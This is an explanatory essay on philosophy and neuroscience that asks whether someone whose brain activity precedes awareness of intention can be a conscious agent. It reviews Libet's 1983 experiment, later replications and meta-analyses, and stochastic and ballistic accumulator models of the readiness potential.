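# Consciousness as a requirement for agency: can someone whose motor commands precede awareness be a conscious agent?

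## What does it mean to be a conscious agent?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something to which things merely happen. Most people believe they are conscious agents, meaning that they know what they are about to do and that their conscious intention causes them to do it. Philosophers argued over that belief long before anyone could record brain activity. The debate changed in 1983, when the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published evidence that the brain starts preparing a voluntary movement about a third of a second before the moment people report first being aware of wanting to move.

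Suppose a woman sits at a desk with one finger on a key. An experimenter has asked her to press it once, whenever she likes. She waits a while, then presses it.

In the everyday account, she formed a conscious intention to press, the intention led her brain to send a command to her finger, and the finger went down. *Mental Causation After Libet and Soon* points out that if conscious intentions cause movements, they ought to come before the neural and muscular events that produce those movements. But in the sequence that Big Questions Online's *What Are the Implications of the Free Will Debate for Individuals and Society?* gives as typical of the experiments, the brain activity comes first, then awareness of a decision, intention or urge, and then the flexed wrist or pushed button. This order depends on the accuracy of people's reports of their own awareness, which some researchers doubt.

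Suppose the woman's brain works this way. Whether this should bother her depends on what she meant by calling herself a conscious agent, and both "conscious" and "agent" need clarifying.

### Agents and actions

Someone who raises an arm to get a book from a high shelf is acting. If a friend lifts the arm by the wrist, or a spasm jerks it upwards, the arm moves in much the same way, but the person has not acted. Any account of action has to explain this contrast, which comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

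The most widely held explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, is causal. A movement is an intentional action if the right mental states of the agent cause it in the right way. The right states are the desires, beliefs and, in most recent versions, intentions that make sense of the movement from the agent's own point of view. The woman wants to do what the experimenter asked, believes that pressing the key will do it, and intends to press it, and these states cause her finger to go down. An unintentional action counts as an action because the agent does it by doing something intentional. If the click of the key wakes a colleague in the next room, waking him is something she did, because she did it by pressing the key, which she meant to do. An agent, on this theory, is a being organised so that its mental states can cause its movements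 in this way.

It is hard to say what "in the right way" means. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work laid the ground for the theory, imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to get rid of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hands go slack. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but the climber has not acted. The same could happen to the woman at her desk if intending to press the key made her so nervous that her finger twitched. Philosophers have proposed several ways of ruling out such cases, called deviant causal chains, but Davidson was pessimistic that any would work. The problem matters for the key press because whether she acted depends partly on what happens between her intention and the movement, which is the interval the experimenters have been timing.

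Some apparent actions do not fit the theory well. A cat pouncing on a mouse and an infant reaching for a toy both behave purposively, but neither clearly has reasons and intentions in the full sense. The same is true of many adult habits. Many writers therefore accept a less demanding notion, on which a creature is an agent if it pursues a goal and has some control over what it is doing.

The standard theory does not mention consciousness. Davidson discussed a cook who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste, without being aware at the time of the attitudes behind the act. He thought the action was still intentional, provided the cook would have reasoned from those attitudes had he been aware of them. Few philosophers would be happy to say that *all* our actions might be like the cook's, but the definition of action allows it. This is why Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, can set out the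 minimal conditions for agency first and then treat conscious agency as a further topic.

Philosophers also disagree about which part of the sequence is the action, and Pacherie (2012) distinguishes three views. Some identify the action with a mental event near the start, such as a trying. Others identify it with the bodily movement, provided the movement has the right mental cause, and still others with the whole causal process. The choice affects how we interpret the timing results. If the woman's pressing of the key is the whole process, the early activity in her brain may be the first part of her pressing it, and it would be odd to object that something else began the action before she did.

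### Urges, intentions, volitions and commands

Several different things can precede a key press, and people who argue about the experiments do not always say which one they mean. This led Haggard, Mele and colleagues to draw up definitions in *Free Will Lexicon* for scientists and philosophers to follow when applying for research grants.

They give two senses of "urge". One is wanting to do something. The other is a conscious sensation that one is about to move, or wants to. A person can have this sensation without intending anything, since direct electrical stimulation of the brain can produce it. In both senses, an urge doesn't commit a person to acting on it, so the woman may feel a pull towards pressing the key and not press it.

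To intend something, by contrast, is to be settled on doing it, at least for the time being. A distal intention is an intention to do something later, and a proximal intention is an intention to do something now. When the woman agreed to the experimenter's request, she acquired a distal intention to press the key at some point. As Haggard and colleagues note, the two kinds can also differ in content. A distal intention may contain hardly any detail about when or how to act, whereas a proximal one may specify the movement quite exactly.

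"Volition" is the most troublesome of these words. *How Does Neuroscience Affect Our Conception of Volition?* (Roskies, 2010) found no agreed concept of it in either philosophy or science, and sorted the research into five strands: the initiation of action, intention, decision, inhibition and control, and the feeling of agency. *Against Unconscious Volition* (Bayne, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, which is more helpful here. It defines a volition as a mental representation that starts and guides behaviour, and that exists only while it is doing so. Intentions, by contrast, can last through periods when nothing is going on in the mind. The woman's distal intention survives while she wonders what to have for lunch, but her volition exists only when she presses. Bayne takes volitions to be roughly what other philosophers call proximal intentions.

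In *Sense of Agency*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Haggard (2026) defines a voluntary motor command as a signal that particular areas of the cortex send, directly or indirectly, to the motor neurons driving the muscles. This is much more specific than "brain activity before a movement". Some of that activity may only make a movement more likely without triggering a particular one, and calling it a command would be a mistake.

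Nobody is ever aware of a motor command as such. Velmans (1991), in *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?*, gives the example of speech, in which the tongue may change shape as many as twelve times a second, in close coordination with the rest of the vocal apparatus, while the speaker notices only the talking. So the claim that a person's motor commands precede awareness must refer to awareness of the intention or the movement, not of the commands themselves.

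### Conscious in what sense?

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is something it is like to have an itch. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Haggard and colleagues add a third notion, reflexive consciousness, which a state has if its subject is aware of being in it. They leave open whether these are three separate things.

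All three kinds of consciousness could apply to the woman's intention to press. There may be something it is like to have the intention, though perhaps not much. Bayne argues that the experience of acting usually stays at the margins, because a person picking up a glass attends to the glass. Her intention is access conscious if she can reason with it, for instance by holding off when she remembers that the experimenter has left the room. It is reflexively conscious if she is aware that she has it. An experimenter who asks her *when* she first became aware of her intention is asking about reflexive consciousness, so the intention could have been conscious in another way a little sooner.

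A second distinction is between personal-level descriptions, which apply to the whole person, and subpersonal ones, which apply to the person's parts. In Bayne's example of a walk on a beach, you decide to take the walk, while systems inside you perform the computations that steer your feet between the boulders. Similarly, the woman intends to press the key, and cells in her motor cortex send the command. Much of the alarm about the experiments comes from sentences that mix the two levels, such as "her brain decided before she did".

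Processes, as well as states, can be conscious, and here Velmans separated three things that people tend to run together. A mental process might be conscious in the sense that

- one is conscious of the process itself;
- it results in a conscious experience;
- consciousness causally affects the process.

A person can be conscious of the results of a process without being conscious of the process itself. Someone reading a sentence is conscious of the words and of understanding them, but not of how the marks became words. The woman pressing the key may be conscious of parts of the process that leads to the key press, such as a feeling of "about now", and she is conscious of the press itself. On the everyday account, her consciousness also causes her finger to move.

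In *Preconscious Free Will*, Velmans argues that a process can be conscious in either of the other two senses without consciousness carrying it out. Being conscious of a process does not make consciousness responsible for it, just as watching paint dry has no effect on the paint. And an experience that results from a process comes too late to carry out that process. Both points seem right, but such an experience could still affect the next process. To rule this out, Velmans argues that whatever enters awareness has already had the brain's focal attention, which he thinks accounts by itself for all the later effects that people credit to awareness. That claim is much more contestable than the one about paint.

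### Five readings of "conscious agent"

The phrase "conscious agent" can mean at least five things, and a motor command that precedes awareness is a problem for some of them but irrelevant to others.

On the least demanding reading, a conscious agent is a conscious being that acts. The woman is conscious, and she presses the key. The action itself need not be conscious. Someone who drums their fingers on a desk while chatting to a friend would qualify even if they had no awareness of the drumming, though Bayne, who discusses such cases, thinks a faint background awareness is always there. Motor commands that precede awareness are compatible with this reading as long as the key press still counts as the woman's action. By the standard theory, it does if her intentions caused it, whether or not they were conscious. But Bayne maintains, against several other philosophers, that volitions are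 conscious by their very nature. If he is right, a command with nothing conscious behind it may have no volition behind it either, and it becomes unclear whether pressing the key was something she did.

In a stronger sense, a conscious agent is *an agent that is aware of what it is doing*. According to Jennifer Hornsby, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (1998), people who act intentionally know what they are doing, or at least what they are trying to do, without having to observe themselves as others might. She asks us to imagine that somebody else can move a person's finger through wires attached to the person's nerves. The finger's owner would not be acting, and would presumably lack the characteristic experience of acting. This experience accompanies the action and does not have to come before the motor command. If the woman becomes aware of her intention a fraction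 of a second before her finger moves, she knows what she is doing while she is doing it. Evidence that such awareness is often wrong would be more worrying. Errors do occur, and Haggard notes that people sometimes feel they have done things they haven't, and sometimes fail to feel responsible for things they have done.

A third reading is *an agent that can report its intentions*. This takes language or something close to it, which excludes cats and infants. Someone whose motor commands precede awareness can still be a conscious agent in this sense, because they can report an intention even if the report comes late. The experiments that raised the problem depend on participants being able to report their intentions.

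A conscious agent can also be *an agent whose conscious states guide its actions* by shaping, sustaining or stopping them. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, defends a view of this kind while granting that nonconscious processes are extensively involved in behaviour. If motor commands precede awareness, consciousness can't guide the start of an action, but this leaves the rest open to conscious guidance. How much this threatens the view depends on the action, since the rest is nearly all of cooking a meal but only about a fifth of a second of a key press. Velmans's argument also threatens the view, because if consciousness never causally affects any mental process, it would guide nothing even if Libet had found that awareness came first.

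Early commands most directly challenge the reading of "conscious agent" as *an agent whose conscious states start its motor commands*. This is the everyday account of the key press, and a cause cannot come after its effect. If the command goes out before the woman is conscious of any intention to press now, then her conscious intention to press now did not send it. She consciously formed a distal intention when she agreed to take part, well before the brain activity in question, but that intention did not settle on a moment, so something else has to explain why her finger went down when it did. A better defense is that the case against her assumes both that the early activity is a command, rather than something that only makes movement more likely, and that people are right about when they became aware. Either assumption could be false.

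## What did Libet's experiment measure?

Both assumptions are about measurements of when the brain activity started and when the person became aware. The method for timing the brain activity is almost twenty years older than Libet's experiment.

In the spring of 1964, the neurologist Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke, at the university hospital in Freiburg, Germany, set out to find brain activity that comes before a voluntary movement. They were frustrated that other laboratories studied the brain almost entirely as something that reacts to stimuli. As Deecke recalls in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, they soon had trouble isolating this activity. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, and the small change that goes with one movement is hidden by much larger fluctuations. Researchers get around this by averaging many stretches of recording,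 lined up on a common event. This is easy when the event is a flash of light that the experimenter controls, but nobody knows in advance when a person will choose to move.

Kornhuber's solution was to record the EEG and the electrical activity of the muscles on magnetic tape, then play the tape backwards so that a computer could average the EEG back in time from each movement. The tape recorder could not play in reverse, so the researchers took the reels off, turned them round and put them back. Averaging preserves activity that regularly goes with the movement, while unrelated fluctuations tend to cancel because they are positive about as often as negative. These fluctuations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of movements, to a tenth of their size after 100 movements and about a sixth after 40.

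The remaining signal was a slow negative drift of 10 to 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt). Kornhuber and Deecke (1965), in *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen*, described it in 12 students over 94 experiments, each with more than 100 movements. On average the drift started 1 to 1.5 seconds before the muscles became active, with a range of 0.4 to 4 seconds across experiments. They named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential (RP). It was larger when participants were concentrating on the task and smaller when they had lost interest. It did not appear when the experimenter moved a participant's finger by pulling a string. The RP therefore seems to occur when someone raises an arm but not when a friend lifts it for them, which is why people took it for a sign of acting and not merely of moving.

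Because the readiness potential (RP) is an average over 40 movements, it doesn't show when the activity began before any single movement. The average also includes only stretches of recording that ended in a movement, so it can't show whether similar drifts occur without one. That matters a great deal for whether the RP is a command to move.

### The 1983 experiment

In *Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked participants when they became aware of wanting to move, which Kornhuber and Deecke had not done. Libet's team recruited six right-handed college students but based the results on five, because the sixth had a very weak readiness potential and poor recordings.

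Each participant lay back in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen. A spot of light moved around the edge like the second hand of a clock, completing a circle every 2.56 seconds. The rim was marked with 60 "seconds", each equal to about 43 milliseconds (ms) of real time. The device goes back to Wilhelm Wundt, a nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology, who used it to study how people perceive the timing of stimuli. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, point out that Wundt and his contemporaries already knew that the times people read off it were inaccurate.

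Participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen and wait for the spot to go round once. They then flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions the experimenters also told them to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time" and not to plan when to move. Anyone who blinked had to let the spot go round again before moving, so that the need to blink would not prompt the movement. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, which counted as time zero.

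Participants made 40 movements in a series, and each series gave one averaged RP. A few seconds after every movement, the participant reported where the spot had been at a particular moment. Which moment it was depended on the series:

- In W series, it was when they first became aware of wanting to make the movement.
- In M series, it was when they became aware that they had actually moved.
- In S series, nobody moved. Participants waited for a faint pulse on the back of the hand, which came at random times, and reported when they felt it.

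The S series was a control. The experimenters knew when each pulse had arrived, so they could measure the error in the reports, and they gave participants a rough idea of their accuracy after each series. No such independent record exists for wanting to move, so the best available check was to collect the reports in two ways. In some sessions participants read the spot's position off the dial. In others the spot stopped somewhere on the dial after the movement, and participants said only whether they had become aware of wanting to move when the spot was at an earlier position, a later one or the same one. Both methods gave similar times, so W does not depend on people's skill at reading numbers off a dial.

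It is less clear which mental event W is the time of. The experimenters described the experience to participants as "wanting" to move, an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", and the participants mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". An urge is not yet an intention, and Libet's participants sometimes felt one, did not move, and waited for another. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, note that wanting and intending may involve different brain processes that start at different times. If they do, W may be the time of an urge, and the woman's intention to press now may have begun at another time. In three series, participants also said that a few movements had surprised them because they had not noticed any urge beforehand.

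### The timeline of one key press

Suppose the woman at her desk had been one of Libet's participants, and the timing of her key press had matched the averages exactly. Time zero is the moment her muscles become active.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about −1,000 ms | Main rise of the RP begins, if she has been planning when to move |
| about −550 ms | Main rise of the RP begins, if she has not |
| about −200 ms | Reported awareness of wanting to press (W) |
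| about −150 ms | The same awareness after Libet's correction |
| about −85 ms | Reported awareness of having moved (M) |
| 0 | Muscles become active |
| about +60 ms | The key registers the press |

The last row comes from *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (2021). Braun, Wessler and Friese needed the figure to compare studies that timed muscle activity with studies that timed button presses.

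The famous gap of about 350 ms comes from the 20 series in which participants recalled no planning and the RP had its typical shape. In those series, the main rise of the RP began 535 ms before the muscles became active, and mean W was 192 ms before. In the 12 series where participants remembered planning some of the movements, the gap was about 800 ms. Libet thought the unplanned series were more important because their early activity could not come from a plan the participant already knew about.

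The correction comes from the S series, in which participants reported the pulse on the hand about 50 ms before it happened, on average. If they made the same error about wanting to move, the true time of W was around −150 ms instead of −200 ms, and the gap grows to about 400 ms. The correction strengthens Libet's result, but it assumes that people misjudge the timing of an urge by as much as they misjudge the timing of a touch, which nobody can check directly.

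M, the time participants gave for their movement, came before their muscles were active, and the correction removes only about half of the discrepancy. Libet and colleagues suggested that people might be aware of the outgoing signal to the muscles rather than the movement itself. The early M would be an important finding about awareness of motor commands if it were reliable, but later studies mostly put M at or just after the start of the movement.

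The results also varied widely around these averages. Mean W for a single series ranged from 54 to 422 ms before the movement, and the main rise of the RP began anywhere from 225 to 1,400 ms before it. The RP is a slow, bumpy drift, so deciding where it starts is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers did it by eye, with a second person checking, and also calculated the point after which 90% of the area under the curve lay. The two methods usually agreed in unplanned series, but not always. In two series from one participant, the RP preceded W by only about 15 ms on the first method and by more than 400 ms on the second.

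The averaged RP began before mean W in all 37 series. Libet and colleagues argued that a few movements with unusually early RPs could not explain this, because such movements would not turn up in every series and the main rise in unplanned series was too abrupt. Their argument addresses occasional outliers, but it does less to rule out start times that routinely vary widely from one movement to the next. They could not measure that variation because they had only averaged RPs.

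### What Libet concluded

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain's initiation of a spontaneous voluntary act "can and usually does begin unconsciously". By "unconscious" they meant anything that is not consciously experienced, and they referred specifically to awareness that people could recall or report.

Libet and colleagues were less careful about what the brain had done by −550 ms. They wrote that it "decides" to initiate the act or, "at the least", prepares to initiate it. These are very different, since a brain that has only begun preparing may not yet have issued any command. The experiment measured when the RP began, which is the same in either case. Libet and colleagues considered whether the decision might come only when fluctuating activity crosses a threshold, perhaps around the time of W. They answered that something must still have started the process when the RP began,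 and whether that is so has become the main dispute about the RP.

Libet and his colleagues still saw a role for consciousness in action. They thought that a person could call off a movement in the last 150 to 200 ms before it began, and that their evidence did not rule out conscious initiation when people deliberate about what to do. They did suggest extending the result to other spontaneous acts. Later writers made the stronger claim that free will does not exist. Braun and colleagues name the psychologists John Bargh and Daniel Wegner among those who based it on Libet's findings.

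Deecke, one of the RP's discoverers, thought even Libet had gone too far. He accepted that the process starts unconsciously but saw no reason to think this makes an act unfree. He thought the decision worth studying was the one participants made before any recording began, when they agreed to the experimenter's instructions. This is a good objection to large conclusions about freedom, but the woman's distal intention does not explain why she pressed the key when she did.

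### How well has the result held up?

Nobody repeated the whole experiment for 35 years, until Dominik, Dostál and colleagues published *EEG data and introspective reports from the Libet's experiment replication* (2018). Their eight participants each came for seven sessions about a week apart, the first for training. The replication used the same 2.56-second clock, series of 40 movements and two ways of reporting as Libet's experiment. It also repeated Libet's tests in which participants moved at a time fixed in advance.

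Triggiani and colleagues found the same order of events as Libet, but their participants reported later times. On average, W was 105 ms later than Libet's, M 117 ms later and the report of the skin pulse 193 ms later. That puts W about 100 ms before the movement began, M slightly after it began and the felt pulse nearly 150 ms after the real one. They suspected that their participants lacked the training with skin pulses that Libet's had received.

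Libet moved W 50 ms later because participants reported the pulse too early. The same correction, applied to the new figures, would move W almost 150 ms earlier, to about −250 ms, which is still well after the RP typically starts. But a correction whose direction depends on how much practice people have had with a different task is not much use for timing awareness.

Another replication, *Lost in time* (2015), describes one participant for whom one method of fixing the RP's onset reversed Libet's order, so that the intention came first. This is only one person and one method. But the everyday account of action is about each person's own conscious intention, so an order that holds on average and fails for some individuals would be a weaker result than the headlines suggest.

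Braun and colleagues pooled all 43 studies they could find, published between 1983 and 2019, with 804 participants. Half the studies had 14 participants or fewer. The pooled results show the same order of events as Libet's. Brain activity began 479 ms before reported intention (W), with a 95% confidence interval of 344 to 614 ms. W came 122 ms before the muscles became active, later than Libet's 200 ms, and M came 13 ms after.

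The confidence interval describes how precisely the studies estimate the average gap. The prediction interval estimates where the true gap would fall in most new studies of the same kind, and it runs from 116 to 842 ms. Brain activity comes first across that whole range, so the order looks secure, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

The evidence for this gap is also thin. Only six of the 43 studies, with 53 participants in total, reported both times. Another six recorded brain activity alongside reports of intention or awareness but did not publish when the activity began, and their authors did not supply the figures. The studies that did report the onset defined it differently, and some used a later signal specific to one hand instead of the ordinary RP. There were signs that small studies with smaller gaps might be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered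 the estimate to 422 ms.

None of these problems is nearly large enough to close the gap. A more serious worry is that people may systematically misjudge when an urge began. Pooling can't fix that, because thirty studies that rely on such judgments would agree with one another and still be wrong. The W times do vary with details that should not matter. People who answered with a mouse or keyboard put their intention 131 ms before the movement, while people who answered aloud put it only 56 ms before.

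### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

One way around small timing errors is to look for brain activity so early that no plausible error could account for it. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) looked for such activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Libet's participants chose only when to move, but participants in this study also chose between a left and a right button, so it could test whether early activity was specific to the choice or just general preparation.

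Participants lay in the scanner watching a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they immediately pressed one of two buttons, then picked out the letter that had been on screen when they decided. To find people who would press both buttons about equally often without being told to, the researchers tested 36 people, scanned 14 and included 12 in the analysis. Participants dated their decision to within a second of the press about nine times out of ten.

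A computer program then learned to recognise the patterns of activity that went with left and right presses. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, towards the back, contained information about the coming choice seven seconds before participants reported making it. Because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds. Errors of a few hundred milliseconds in participants' reports are too small to explain a lead that long.

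However, predictions from these early regions were less than about 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A choice between two equally likely options contains one bit of information, and a prediction that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits. Someone who knows a colleague's habits could probably predict more accurately whether the colleague will order tea or coffee, and nobody would conclude that the colleague hadn't chosen the drink. The word "determinants" in the title is therefore too strong. The scans show only that some brain activity was already slightly biased toward one option.

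Low accuracy has two possible explanations, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. The choice may still have been open, with the early activity only biasing it. Or the brain may already have made the choice, and the scanner, which measures blood oxygen in blocks of tissue three millimetres across, detected only a faint trace of it.

Soon and colleagues found that the motor cortex, which drives the muscles, contained information about left or right only around the time of the press. They used this to argue that participants had not secretly decided early, since an early decision would have shown up there as preparation of one hand. The finding also means that the signal seven seconds earlier was not a motor command. In a press release on the German news service idw, the researchers said they did not yet know where the final decision is made, or whether a person can still reverse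 a choice prepared by the regions carrying the early signal.

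## Is the brain activity that comes first a command to move?

The activity that the fMRI study found seven seconds before a choice was not a motor command, but the readiness potential (RP) is harder to classify. It is prominent over the motor areas of the cortex and grows until the movement begins, so many researchers have taken its start as the moment of an unconscious decision to move.

Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, use "decision" for a brain event that leads to movement, whether or not anything conscious accompanies it. On what they call the early-decision account, this event happens when the readiness potential (RP) leaves its baseline, and the rest of the drift follows from it. On that account, if the woman at her desk matches Libet's averages, her key press was already under way about 350 ms before she was aware of wanting to press. On the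 late-decision account, the decision comes very close to the movement, after most of the RP. The early drift would then make a key press more likely without being a command to press.

### What the average leaves out

The philosopher Alfred Mele has long objected to conclusions drawn by averaging brain activity backwards from movements. Such an average includes only recordings that ended in a movement, so it can't show how often the same ramp in activity occurs without one. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, call this biased sampling, because researchers look for a ramp before each movement without checking whether a movement follows every ramp.

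Suppose that drifts like the RP occur 200 times in an hour and that a movement follows 40 of them. A drift would then lead to a movement only one time in five, too rarely for anyone to call it a command. The average over those 40 movements would still look the same as if the other 160 drifts had never happened.

The obvious remedy is to look for the RP before single movements and check whether it also occurs at other times. This has proved very difficult because the RP is only about a tenth of the size of the background fluctuations in an EEG. In 2021, Schurger and colleagues reviewed the few attempts. In one, the candidate RPs came at variable times before the movement and were statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary fluctuations of a resting brain. Attempts to predict movements in real time did only modestly better than chance. If a drift that looks like an RP occurs without a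 movement, the recording does not show whether it is a chance lookalike or a real RP that failed to produce a movement.

A smooth average can also come from trials in which the signal is not smooth. If activity jumped suddenly before each movement, but at a different time in each trial, the average would still change gradually as the movement approached.

### A threshold and some noise

Mele's objection shows that the RP might not be a command, but it leaves open what else the RP could be. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed an answer in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. They borrowed a type of model that psychologists use to explain how people judge faint or ambiguous sights. In these models, evidence adds up in the brain until it reaches a threshold, and then the person responds. Libet's participants had no evidence to go on,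 but Schurger's team proposed that the same mechanism was at work, running mostly on the brain's own random fluctuations.

Their model, a stochastic accumulator, follows the level of activity, x, through time. In each small step of time, x changes by

dx = (I − kx)·dt + c·ξ·√dt

and the movement starts when x first reaches a threshold. The symbols are as follows:

- I is a constant push towards the threshold. It represents the mild pressure to get on with it that comes from having agreed to move at some point. The 2012 paper calls it "urgency", and later papers call it the "imperative".
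- k is the leak. Activity drains away in proportion to how much there is, so the leak is kx.
- dt is the length of the time step, a thousandth of a second.
- ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
- c sets the size of the noise.

Schurger and colleagues fixed c at 0.1. They chose the other values so that the simulated waiting times matched how long people waited before pressing, which gave I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298.

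Without noise, activity climbs from zero, but the leak grows with it, and activity levels off when the leak equals the push. That happens when I = kx, so x = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. This is below the threshold, so the woman never presses the key. Noise scatters activity around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k), which is 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 higher than 0.22, less than one standard deviation, so an ordinary fluctuation will carry activity across it within seconds. With noise but no push, activity would scatter around zero, three standard deviations below the threshold, and the woman would typically take minutes to press the key.

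The noise term uses the square root of dt because random steps partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of elapsed time. If the noise were proportional to dt instead, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.003, and the threshold would be about 25 standard deviations away, too far for the noise to reach in practice.

The leak also determines how long a fluctuation lasts. With k at 0.5, a chance rise fades to about a third of its size in two seconds. Activity at one moment is therefore strongly correlated with activity a moment earlier, and this autocorrelation produces the ramp.

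### Why a ramp appears with no decision at its start

Suppose an investor leaves an order to sell a share as soon as its price reaches £100. The price wanders up and down until one day it gets there. Someone who collected hundreds of such sales and averaged the prices day by day over the weeks before the sale would find a smooth climb to £100. Nobody made a decision when the climb began. It appears because the average includes only the price movements that ended at £100 and leaves out those that reached £97 and fell back.

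The accumulator works in the same way. Activity is at the threshold at the moment of crossing in every trial. Because fluctuations take a couple of seconds to fade, activity was probably a little lower half a second earlier, and lower still two seconds earlier. Averaging the trials backwards from the crossings therefore gives a curve that rises more and more steeply towards the threshold. The RP is a negative voltage, so the curve looks like an RP when turned upside down. The curve has no real beginning, because it rises so gradually at first. In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues conclude that if the RP has this shape, there is no principled reason to pick one point as its onset, though they note that in some experiments it looks more like a straight line.

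The 2012 team used the values they had obtained from the waiting times, unchanged, to predict the shape of the RP. The prediction accounted for 96% of the variation in the average RP of 14 participants, from three seconds to 150 ms before the button press. The model may also explain why crayfish show a build-up of one or two seconds before they spontaneously start walking, which is hard to attribute to planning. If slow fluctuations are common to nervous systems in general, an animal that moves when activity crosses a threshold should show a build-up whether or not it plans anything.

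A good fit to a curve is fairly weak evidence, because different processes can produce the same curve. But the model, unlike the classic reading, also predicts that activity will sometimes be near the threshold when the person is not about to move, because activity is always drifting closer to the threshold and further away.

Schurger and colleagues tested this with a version of Libet's task that they named *Libetus interruptus*. Thirteen participants waited and pressed a button whenever they liked, but in some trials they heard a click at an unpredictable moment and had to press at once. Someone whose activity was already close to the threshold should press sooner. In the half second before the click, the EEG was more negative in trials with the fastest third of responses than in those with the slowest third, at the same electrode that picked up the RP. The participants could not have been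 preparing to respond to the click, because they did not know it was coming.

People who responded quickly to the click might have been about to press anyway. The researchers therefore asked participants to say "coincidence" if the click came just as they were going to move, and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. The fast responses also came no later in the trial than the slow ones, so readiness that grew as people waited does not explain the difference. A defender of the early-decision account could still say that unconscious preparation starts and stops several times in a trial. Schurger and colleagues replied that this is essentially their own view, with "preparation" in place of "fluctuations". They added that on Libet's account participants would have had to call off those movements consciously, and none reported doing so. They claimed only that the RP *could* reflect spontaneous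 fluctuations, not that they had proved it.

### Rival explanations of the ramp

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that the case for random fluctuations is weaker than most summaries suggest, mainly because nobody has measured the fluctuations. The evidence for them is that the model that includes them fits averaged data. Haynes also worked on the fMRI study that predicted choices seconds ahead.

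Another model, the linear ballistic accumulator, fits too. Activity starts each trial at a random level and rises in a straight line at a random rate until it reaches the threshold. The model draws both numbers once, when the trial begins, and nothing random happens after that. With a threshold of 6,000, a trial that starts at 2,000 and rises by one unit per step crosses after 4,000 steps, while a trial that starts at 3,000 and rises by two units per step crosses after 1,500. The model produces realistic waiting times and a ramp shaped like the RP. It also predicts the result of the interruption test, since activity that has already risen further when the click comes has less far to go.

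| | What produces the ramp | What the start of the RP marks | When the moment of pressing becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic reading | Preparation that follows an unconscious decision | The decision | At the start of the RP |
| Stochastic accumulator | A steady push and slow random fluctuations | No particular event | When activity crosses the threshold |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | A steady rise at a rate that varies between trials | No particular event | When the trial begins |

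Bogler and colleagues also found that the noise in the 2012 model contributes less to reaching the threshold than the model's popular description implies. By the time activity crosses the threshold, the constant push has contributed 0.7 on average, and the noise has contributed nothing on average, because its ups and downs cancel. The leak has removed the difference between 0.7 and the threshold. In slow trials, the noise has mostly held activity back. More than half of the simulated trials cross within five seconds, while average activity is still climbing, so activity does not usually level off just below the threshold until a chance fluctuation carries it over. Because the push is the same in every trial, the noise explains why some waits are longer than others. But the push accounts for most of the rise to the threshold, and it represents the task that the participant agreed to do.

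Another revision concerns the noise. The 2012 model uses white noise, in which each random number is independent of the last. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, pointed out that noise in real nervous systems is correlated over long periods, and fed the accumulator noise of that kind. This makes the model more realistic, and it predicts a relationship between the shape of a person's RP, how long they wait and when they report deciding. But it also makes it harder to argue that movement waits for a random fluctuation. With the published values for this version, the push alone would take activity to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, which is above the threshold of 0.1256. Bogler and colleagues note that activity would therefore cross the threshold with no noise at all.

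To separate the models, researchers need evidence about when the timing of a movement becomes fixed, and some results suggest that this happens early. In an experiment by Murakami and colleagues that Bogler and colleagues discuss, rats could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one, and sometimes gave up waiting. Certain neurons in the rats' motor cortex carried information about how long they would wait, mostly around the start of the trial or even before it. That is hard to explain if the timing stays open until the last moment. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice several seconds prior* (2022) reports that researchers could use activity across the cortex to predict, three to five seconds ahead, when mice would pull a lever for water.

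A slowly drifting signal will differ between the moments just before a movement and moments several seconds earlier, even if nothing specific to the movement has happened yet. A computer program can therefore learn to tell the two apart, and make predictions like these, without detecting a decision. Mele's objection applies here too, because the better comparison is with waits of the same length that ended in no movement.

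Other evidence suggests that some consistent preparation, not just noise, precedes a self-timed movement. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), participants waiting for a target in a visual task could choose to skip ahead, or in other blocks skipped when told to. The EEG varied less and less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and the decrease was greater when people had chosen the moment themselves. A stochastic accumulator model can still reproduce this, but only with the added assumption that the noise feeding it shrinks before the movement.

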